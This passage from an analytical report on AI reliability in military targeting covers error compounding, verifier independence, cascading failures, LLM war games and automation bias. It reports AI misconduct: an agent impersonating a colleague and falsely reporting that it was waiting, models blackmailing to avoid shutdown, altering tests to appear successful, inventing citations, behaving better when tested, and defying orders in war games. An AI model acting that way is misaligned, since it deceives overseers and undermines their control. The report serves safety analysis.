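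Checking along the way also saves work. With the better check after every ten steps, the agent carries out about 109 steps on average, including repeats. With the same check only at the end, it would carry out about 233 on average, and the result would be right 85 percent of the time.

These figures hold only if the check never rejects correct work and each new attempt has an independent chance of success. The second condition often fails. If the database lists the cement works as a storage site, the agent will read the same false entry on every attempt. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 56 of them the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would have repeated the fault. A check must therefore be able to send a task back to its plan or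 sources, as well as to the last checkpoint.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as new words came up. Accuracy fell as the task went on. When they planted wrong answers in earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later ones, including larger models. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers more varied tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 44 percent in the last, and agents rarely recovered from a first error.

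*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that errors at different steps are correlated and argues that this makes long tasks much less reliable than the formula predicts. That is true if errors become more frequent as a task goes on, but correlation can also make long tasks more reliable than predicted. If an agent makes no errors in nine runs out of ten and gets a tenth of the steps wrong in the other, its average error rate is still 1 percent per step, but about 90 percent of its runs succeed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a similar pattern in a simulated vending-machine business, where capable models made a profit in most runs but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. The survey treats independent compounding as a useful baseline rather than an established law. The 37 percent figure shows why long chains are risky, but a military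 would have to measure its own agents on its own tasks to know how often they fail.

### How independent a checker can be

A catch rate of 30 percent is plausible even for a capable model when it checks its own work. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites an experiment in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5 percent of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias with questions about medical images. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves, even when they weren't told who had written them.

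Extra checkers help less when they make the same errors, as with the gun's two sensors. Han works out the mathematics for when the faulty segments that survive one check are the ones most likely to survive the next, and the table applies this calculation to the 100-step task. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of faulty segments and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, then 3.25 percent of faulty segments get past both (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of that size between the errors of pairs of open models.

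| Check after every ten steps | Faulty segments missed | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% |
| One checker that catches 30% | 70% | 49% |
| Ten such checkers with identical blind spots | 70% | 49% |
| Ten such checkers that err independently | 3% | 97% |
| One checker that catches 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Two such checkers, correlation 0.25 | 3.25% | 97% |
| Two such checkers that err independently | 1% | 99% |

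Evidence on how often real models make the same errors is mixed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula, nine such judges are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

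But in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three newer models from different companies checked longer pieces of work, and their errors overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. A second model may therefore be worth having, but its independence has to be measured on the task it will check. The test should use errors that the first model really made, since planted errors may be easier to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors are harder for checkers to catch, partly because they contain fewer obvious flaws such as self-contradictions. A checker may therefore need replacing when the military upgrades the model it checks.

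Checking a conclusion against different evidence is often better than checking it with a different model. If the summary of an informant's report leaves out the word "possibly", a second model that reads only the summary cannot recover it, whoever built that model. A recent satellite image might show washing lines and children, which would suggest that civilians live there. In 1999, several US officials knew where the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was because they had been there, but nobody consulted them about the target.

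### Safeguards for a chain of steps

The easiest safeguard is to use fewer steps. If each step is 99 percent reliable, a 50-step task succeeds about 61 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a 100-step task. Ordinary code can copy coordinates and convert units, so the agent has fewer chances to get them wrong.

Each remaining statement needs a record of where it came from (its *provenance*). For the cement works, the record would contain the informant's exact words, the date, the level of confidence and every later statement that relied on those words. Software could then detect that the "two sources" were one informant, and reject any unsourced claim before storing it. The agent should raise its confidence only when it adds evidence from an independent source.

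The failures Wang and colleagues studied suggest how much this could help. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. In a separate example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

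According to a language model's annotations of the failed runs, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 percent of them, and provenance was the most direct remedy more often than any other control. Nobody tested these judgments by rerunning the tasks with the controls in place. The sample contains only failures, so it does not show how often agents make errors in general.

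Something flagged an error in 29 of those runs, but no response fully removed it. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief. A provenance record makes a proper correction possible, because staff who discover the furniture can withdraw the informant's guess and everything that depends on it, including the strike plan.

Agents on long tasks periodically compress their notes to save space, and *The Horizon Gap* describes research in which this erased safety constraints from the start of the task. A list of protected sites should therefore be kept in a separate file that ordinary code checks before every nomination, so that the check does not depend on the agent's memory.

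Some errors will get through anyway, so the agent's actions should be reversible for as long as possible. An agent can draft a strike order in a closed workspace, where staff can delete it. Once it has sent the order to an air base, restoring its memory to an earlier point won't recall the aircraft. The restored agent might send the order again, as restored agents have repeated payments.

A person should approve any irreversible step, and should see the original evidence next to the final claim. An officer who sees only "confirmed drone storage site" is likely to approve it, but one who also sees that the original evidence, dated March, said "possibly carrying drones" is more likely to question it. Approval takes time, and a mobile missile launcher may move before the officer decides. The delay matters little for most fixed targets, such as a cement works.

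### Why misalignment is worse than random error

The errors covered so far are mistakes by an agent with the right objective, but training can also produce a misaligned agent, which pursues the wrong one. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two ways this can happen.

In *specification gaming*, a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by rewarding it when people watching through a camera judged that it had succeeded. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. An agent rewarded whenever reviewers approve its target nominations could similarly learn to make weak evidence look strong.

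In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that fits the training equally well. Researchers trained an agent to cross an obstacle course and reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. If every hostile drone in the gun's training data came from the north, its software might learn to treat any drone from the north as hostile.

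CNAS gives three reasons why misalignment is more dangerous than ordinary unreliability. One is that a wrong objective can look right in tests. The agent that ran to the right reached the coin every time until somebody moved it, so more tests on the original courses would not have revealed the problem. Another is that errors are more likely to compound, because the system keeps acting towards the same wrong goal and may resist correction. Redoing a faulty segment helps with random errors, but an agent that has learned to please reviewers will try to do so again on the next attempt.

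Third, greater capability can make some errors worse. A more capable model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, but if it has learned to make weak evidence look strong, it will also do that better. A checker from the same developer may share the flaw, which is one reason CNAS advises agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers.

The argument is sound, but there is little evidence of how often such misalignment occurs in military use. The robotic arm and the coin-seeking agent were simple laboratory systems. In a better-known experiment, Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company where they could read and send emails. Many blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and CNAS accepts that experiments have so far produced more severe misalignment than real deployments. Tests can also understate the problem, since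 some models behave better when they detect a test.

Some findings come from more ordinary conditions. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations even though its written reasoning contradicted them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for a coding task so that it appeared to have succeeded. Both are older models, and CNAS notes that developers have sometimes reduced such behaviour while making models more capable. In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered real outside systems during tests, so the concern is no longer based only on simulated harm.

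A newer paper, *The Horizon Gap*, reports that a model became more misaligned after researchers trained it on artificial records of agents at work, some of which included harmful actions. This happened even when the researchers deleted every harmful action from the records before training. If that result holds more widely, a contractor cannot make training data safe just by removing the harmful examples.

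CNAS suspects that misalignment is more likely in war, where conditions change quickly and enemies try to deceive, but it acknowledges that few researchers have studied this. Until more is known, it is safer to limit what an agent can do than to assume it has learned the right goals. An agent that can only write drafts has few ways to do harm by itself, although a misleading draft can still persuade an officer. CNAS expects growing pressure to relax such limits, because wider access to data and command systems makes a capable agent more useful.

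## Stopping one system's failure from spreading to others

One system's error can do more harm when other systems act on it. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a paper for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that when large numbers of military sensors and weapons contain AI, they may react to one another in ways nobody can model in advance and start a conflict by accident. Stock markets and the internet had already shown this kind of instability, but people could usually repair the damage there. They might not be able to after a chain of failures in software that selects targets, controls fire or responds to incoming missiles.

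Eckersley mainly advised militaries to keep AI out of the decisions that lead to a strike, and to use it for logistics, maintenance, designing equipment and defending against hackers. Militaries should avoid removing humans from the loop or leaving them to make choices that really rest on an algorithm's recommendation. Governments should pay for research into making AI predictable and share it even with rivals, because a Russian weapon that behaves unpredictably endangers Americans too. They should also secure their computers before trusting them with lives, and support international agreements on the systems most prone to instability. Rival militaries should discuss how their systems might set one another off, and agree on designs and checks to prevent it.

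The United States has not followed the main advice, since Maven and similar software now recommend thousands of targets. The warning has some support. In a Navy test off California, one company's drone boat stalled and a rival company's boat ran into it, so a failure in one friendly system led to a failure in another. But Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, repeats the warning about accidental escalation eight years later without naming a case. The evidence that machines could start a war by accident still comes mostly from markets, old false alarms and simulations.

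A failure can spread through shared data, a shared model or update, or automatic reactions, whether among friendly systems or between opposing forces.

### Shared data and the false alert of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass raid with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The same information reached the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled nuclear bombers and missiles. All three sites were showing the output of one computer system, into which test data simulating an attack had leaked. Their screens therefore could not confirm one another, though an officer at any of the sites might have thought they did. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from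 which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard.

Independent sensors exposed the error. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) reports that officers noticed within a minute that some readings did not fit a real attack. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles. Some of this information went straight from the sensors to the other command posts, so the false picture at NORAD could not replace it. The officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from a different moment.

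According to an account by Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive, the president would have had only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, nevertheless assured President Carter that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". In 1985, however, GAO told Congress that the false alerts of this period had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

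The political scientist Scott Sagan objected that the alert might have gone worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, because the satellites would then have shown real launches. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a similar event four months later, when Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles in an exercise and one seemed to be heading for the United States. Independent sensors can show that an attack on a screen is not real, but they help less when the launch is real and people have to work out what it means.

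Brown's first remedy was a rule against connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD later adopted a stronger remedy. It separated testing from the live system by building a facility elsewhere in Colorado Springs to develop and test all its software. Separation worked even if nobody understood the fault, and Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported that tests could not reproduce exactly how the failure had happened.

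More false alarms occurred before that facility was ready. In March 1980, a simulated target was mistaken for a real one during tests at a radar site not yet in service. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that staff had followed the simulation procedures exactly. In June, a failing 46-cent chip caused two more alerts. NORAD's computer regularly sent other command posts messages reporting that zero missiles had been launched, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD then changed the format of its line checks and added error checking to outgoing messages, so that one wrong digit would no longer look like an attack. GAO put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the facilities at more than $16 million.

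An air base can apply the same lessons to its gun. Drills should run on a network with no cable to the firing circuit. Every alert should also carry a record of which sensor detected the object, so that neighbouring bases do not count one sighting three times.

### Shared models and updates

Extra sensors help less when they share causes of failure, as with the gun's radar and camera. If two sensors each fail in 1 percent of uses and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of uses, or once in 10,000.

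Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures come from something that disables both, such as a shared power supply. The shared cause disables both sensors in 0.1 × 0.01 of uses, or once in 1,000. The remaining failures are independent and coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 of uses. The total is 0.00108, so both sensors fail about once in 900 uses, 11 times as often as before. The table applies the same calculation to other arrangements.

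| Sensors, each failing 1 percent of the time | All fail together |
|---|---|
| Two, with independent failures | Once in 10,000 uses |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | Once in 925 uses |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared by all | Once in 999 uses |
| Two, with a hundredth of failures shared | Once in 5,050 uses |

Making the first two sensors less alike helps much more than adding a third, because the shared cause would disable the third too. This is the argument for *diversity*, which means using components that work on different principles or that different people built.

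A model that many units share creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 20 bases have the gun, and each year an update has a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious fault into the gun's classifier. If every base trained and updated its own classifier, about one gun a year would develop a serious fault, and neighbouring bases could help cover for it. If all 20 installed the same update, most years would pass without a serious fault, but about once in 20 years every gun would develop one together. The average number of faulty guns is the same in both cases, but with the shared update, no neighbour has a working gun when the fault appears, and the long quiet periods make the arrangement look safer than it is.

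Twenty separate classifiers would be expensive, and each would be tested less than a single shared one. Two independently developed classifiers, each trained on its own set of pictures and used at half the bases, may be a reasonable compromise.

*Staged updates* are cheaper. The contractor installs a new version at a few bases and waits before sending it to the rest. Suppose a fault has a 10 percent chance of showing up in each week of use at each base. Running the new version at four bases for four weeks gives 16 chances to catch the fault, and the probability of catching it is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81 percent. If it is caught, the other 16 bases never receive the faulty version. All the bases should keep the old version ready to reinstall.

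A staged update catches only faults that show up in ordinary use. If the new version fails against a type of drone that the enemy has not yet flown, a four-week trial will not reveal the fault. When the update is a repair, waiting also leaves most bases with the old version's faults. The Patriot's corrected software reached Dhahran a day too late even without a trial period, so urgent repairs need a shorter trial.

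### Automatic reactions among friendly systems

In the cascading failure described earlier, one gun's mistaken shot led neighbouring bases to lower their thresholds, and two more guns opened fire. Whether such a chain dies out or grows depends on R, the average number of further failures each failure causes. The first failure causes R others and those cause R² more, so the total is 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on. When R is below 1, this sum equals 1 ÷ (1 − R).

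| R | Average total number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | Grows without limit |

In practice, the chain ends when no guns are left to fire or somebody intervenes. The total rises quickly as R approaches 1. Suppose each gun sends its alerts to four neighbours, and each neighbour has a 20 percent chance of firing by mistake in response. R is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and one mistake leads to an average total of five, including the first. If the military connects each gun to a fifth neighbour, R reaches 1. An engineer who assessed that link by itself would see only another useful source of warning and miss its effect on R.

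A good record in peacetime is weak evidence that R is low. If each of four neighbours has a 20 percent chance of reacting to a mistake, the chance that none reacts is 0.8^4, or 41 percent, so many mistakes would cause no cascade. R also rises in a crisis. Commanders choose more aggressive settings and operators expect an attack, so both are more likely to treat a neighbour's alert as real.

Designers can lower R by removing links or by making each reaction less likely. Cutting each gun's neighbours from four to two lowers R to 0.4 and the average total to 1.7. Requiring a gun to detect an intruder with its own radar before it lowers its threshold has the same effect, if that check halves the chance of a mistaken shot. The check works less well when all the guns use the same classifier.

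A *rate limit* restricts how often or how quickly a system may react, which gives people time to step in. Suppose R is 2 and each reaction takes two seconds. Ten seconds after the first mistake, there have been 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 mistaken shots on average. If each gun must wait 30 seconds before changing its settings in response to another base's alert, there has been only one mistaken shot by then, and the operator who fired it may already have reported the error. The limit loosens the links between systems, which critics of normal accident theory recommend as a remedy for tight coupling. However, in a real raid it also keeps the neighbours' guns on their peacetime settings for half a minute.

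An *automatic pause* goes further and stops the reactions when a pattern looks wrong. For example, the network might stop passing on alerts if three guns fire within ten seconds while a long-range radar outside the network shows nothing. The pause should cut only the links. Each gun would keep running but go back to its own sensors and a tested setting, so the bases would lose some warning in a false pause but would still be defended.

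### Automatic reactions between opposing forces

Two opposing forces can form the same kind of chain when each side treats the other's reaction as evidence of an attack. After the American false alerts, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, producing a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive, an official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter that the 1979 alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

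Writers on this risk often compare it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a leading index of American shares fell more than 9 percent, most of it within minutes, and about $1 trillion in value disappeared. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, a large sale of futures contracts set off trading programs that rapidly bought and sold among themselves, deepening the fall. Human investors also sold, making it worse. Each sale made sense for the seller but added to the damage for everyone. The exact cause is still uncertain.

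American exchanges already had *circuit breakers*, rules that halt all trading when a major index moves too fast. After the crash, they added breakers for individual shares. The Center proposes a treaty that would require every military AI system to contain a similar breaker, tied to a measure of escalation such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon involved. If the measure rose too quickly, offensive operations would pause or shrink, while surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

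The Center acknowledges that the comparison has a serious weakness. An exchange can halt all trading at once, so nobody loses by stopping first, but no one can halt both sides of a battle. An attacker could also stay just below the threshold while taking what it wanted, or start a war with a fast advance and benefit when the breaker stopped the defender's counterattack. The Center thinks preventing a larger war is worth some tactical defeats, but a government that expects to be the one defeated has little reason to sign.

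A treaty would also need inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a nuclear treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI. Even if inspectors could confirm that a weapon contained a breaker, the weapon's owner could remove the breaker with a software update after they left.

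But one side may be able to stop an accidental exchange by itself. Suppose each action by side A provokes an average of two by side B, and each action by B provokes an average of half an action by A. Each round trip multiplies A's actions by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the exchange continues indefinitely. If A alone halves its reactions, the multiplier falls to 0.5 and the exchange dies out. A mistaken first shot by A then leads to an average of two actions by A, including that shot, and four by B.

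This limit works only if B is reacting and has not decided to attack. It also requires A to leave more of B's shots unanswered. Designers can reduce that drawback by limiting only retaliation. For example, a gun may keep shooting at drones that approach the base, while a strike on their launch site waits for a person's approval. States can also set up channels for explaining accidents to each other, which help most when the weapons leave time to use them.

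The stock-market comparison therefore works better within one military than between two, because a commander with authority over all the linked bases can stop every gun from firing, much as an exchange can stop all trading.

### War games with language models

Real cases are rare, so researchers have used war games to study how AI might behave in a crisis. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise, five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the leaders of countries. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons, and a language model generated the consequences. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions remained more common. Most of the models took violent or nuclear actions, but rarely. Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer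 models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Payne (2026) tested longer crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

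In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. When a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75 percent of those with a time limit. Under a time limit, its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic nuclear attack.

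Each nuclear-level action in the games also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, a final nuclear warning in one game and a wide campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Models also sometimes tried to take advantage of their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless.

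An accident occurred in 86 percent of the games, but this figure mostly reflects the accident rule. With a 10 percent chance per action, 20 nuclear-level actions would produce at least one accident 88 percent of the time. The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so refusing to concede may have been a sensible way to win. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. Payne replies that the same rules produced very different behaviour. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The rules therefore did not decide everything, but with 21 games, three models and no human players for comparison, the percentages are weak evidence of how often a real crisis would escalate.

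A later experiment without scores or opponents produced much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The results differ from Payne's partly because this study counted answers, while Payne counted games. With a 2 percent chance per turn, a given player would use nuclear weapons in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. That is still far below the 64 to 86 percent of games in which Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons, so the difference in design probably matters too.

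The models' answers also changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer could get different advice by asking the same model again. But consistency would not make the advice safe. Gemini, for example, gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

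Telling models that they are being tested changes the results as well. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. Real evaluations give subtler signs that they are tests, and nobody knows how models would respond to those. But such a large drop from one sentence suggests that a low score in a test is poor evidence that a model will show restraint in use.

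These experiments are more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting wars. Payne's results are a reason to test any AI military adviser with and without a deadline, and to check what happens if the action it recommends turns out more severe than intended. They do not show that a language model would start a war, since a person or another system would still have to act on its advice.

In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider, a co-author of the 2024 experiment, considers human overconfidence the greater danger. Schneider notes that AI players in war games escalated but were also fragile and began to invent facts as the games went on. People made a related mistake in an earlier war game, in which Schneider gave human players a cyber weapon for attacking an enemy's nuclear command system. Players were warned that its effects were uncertain but used it anyway, hoping to escape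 a crisis with no good options. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use it.

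## Giving operators the time and means to catch errors

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person's approval. The gun waits for its operator's approval when the tag receiver fails, and an officer has to approve a strike before the planning agent can order it. Requiring approval makes an accident less likely only if the person can realistically refuse. The table lists what they need in order to do so, using the air base accident as an example.

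| The operator needs | At the air base | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five seconds | Showing each object before the software labels it |
| Independent information | The label on one screen, other data on a second | The camera picture, tag signal and flight schedule on one screen |
| Training | Drills in which the software was always right | Drills with wrong labels |
| Authority to refuse | Blame if a hostile drone gets through | A written rule on when to hold fire |
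| A control that works | A stop that lapses after ten seconds | A stop that lasts until the operator releases it |

If any of these is missing, the person's approval is largely a formality. A drone flying at 60 metres a second, the highest speed the gun is designed to handle, covers the last 150 metres in 2.5 seconds, which is too short for anyone to study a picture, compare it with a schedule and press a button. For such drones, the designers should assume that the operator never stops the gun, which doubles the fault tree's estimate to ten mistaken shootings per million flights. If the screen instead shows each object from 1,500 metres away, the operator has 15 seconds for a fast drone and 30 for a slow one.

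Records can also show that human review is only a formality. Suppose 5 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject only 0.5 percent of all recommendations. Even if every rejection is justified, the reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

If software errs in a share e of cases and reviewers catch a share c of those errors, the errors they miss make up e × (1 − c) of all cases. With an error rate of 5 percent and reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors, 1 percent of the software's recommendations are wrong and go uncaught.

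*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If it reduces the share of errors that operators catch to 30 percent, 3.5 percent of all recommendations will be undetected errors. At 340 recommendations a day, that means about 12 undetected errors instead of three or four.

Better software may not make up for inattentive reviewers. If an upgrade lowers the error rate from 5 to 2 percent but reviewers still catch only 30 percent of errors, errors get through in 1.4 percent of cases, more than with the older software and attentive reviewers.

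### How much time the Iran war left for review

CENTCOM, the US command in charge of the war, counted more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran, or about 340 a day (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). If one person spends ten minutes independently checking each target, the checks take about 57 hours of work a day, which requires about seven people working eight-hour shifts.

A large military can spare seven people for the checks, since they are a small part of the staff it could save by using Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that an Army corps using Maven in exercises needed only about 20 people to match the performance of a famous targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff to draw on.

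Peak periods are harder to staff than average ones. Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and checking them at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of work. More than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged in real time, according to General Dan Caine, quoted by LatestLY. Pilots made 200 strikes in one night on targets they received after take-off, according to a Pentagon briefing reproduced by Iran Watch. Checking those targets would occupy at least four people for a ten-hour night, and some targets would have moved before the check ended. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Checking each for ten minutes would require 167 people working at once.

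AI suggested only some of the targets. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven had suggested "hundreds of targets", so the 57 hours would cover many targets that people chose themselves. The Belgrade embassy bombing shows that those need checking too.

The time reviewers spent on each target is not public. Officers supposedly review every target before a strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which raises the concern that they have less and less time to do so. CENTCOM's commander has said that AI cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Decisions need not be hasty as a result, because much of the old work was gathering data. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering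 data. That leaves about 14 minutes for analysis in an eight-hour day, which could grow to hours if software gathered the data.

CSIS goes further and says Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It infers this from people's ability to validate the AI's labels, and it gives no error rates. Whether judgement suffers depends on how commanders use the time they save, and CSIS also credits Maven with a tenfold increase in targets struck on the first day. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), says militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

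The strike on the school in Minab may show that human approval is a weak safeguard when the reviewer has no independent information. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, though the AI's role remains unresolved. If he is right, having a person in the loop did not keep the missiles from hitting a school. A reviewer who relies on the same outdated satellite image as the software will probably make the same mistake, even with ten minutes to study it.

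There were also fewer other people who might have caught such an error. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to assess risks to civilians and to test major weapons.

### What experiments show about automation bias

Direct evidence from soldiers is scarce. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test three years earlier.

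Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

In the easier rounds, participants could check every feature against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9 percent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI knowledge.

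Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that distrust was the more common problem. The 45 percent figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and 44 percent of rounds included AI advice, which makes about 519 easy rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

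The cadets' lower rate of wrong switches is encouraging, but military training may not have caused it. People were not assigned to West Point at random, and the cadets were already better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice rounds against 52 percent for the civilians. The test also lasted only ten rounds. It measured whether people act on bad advice, but not whether they overlook a danger because the machine has raised no alarm. A gun operator could make the second mistake by ignoring a hostile drone that the software has labelled friendly.

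Accurate software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The AI in the West Point test was wrong about half the time. Reviewers whose software is wrong one time in 20 may trust it more than the test's participants did and catch a smaller share of its errors.

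Confidence labels influenced the cadets but hardly affected the civilians. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. This was a reasonable response, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In service, a label based on tests in clear weather could make well-trained officers trust the software more in fog, when they should trust it less. Labels should therefore include the test conditions.

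Explanations do not reliably help either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), experts at answering questions worked with an AI that showed its answer, its confidence and an explanation. The AI misled them on 1.7 percent of opportunities, and they missed a chance to benefit from it on 3.9 percent. Both rates are low, but the paper also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which teams that saw explanations sometimes deferred blindly to the AI. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective measures get people to verify the output themselves.

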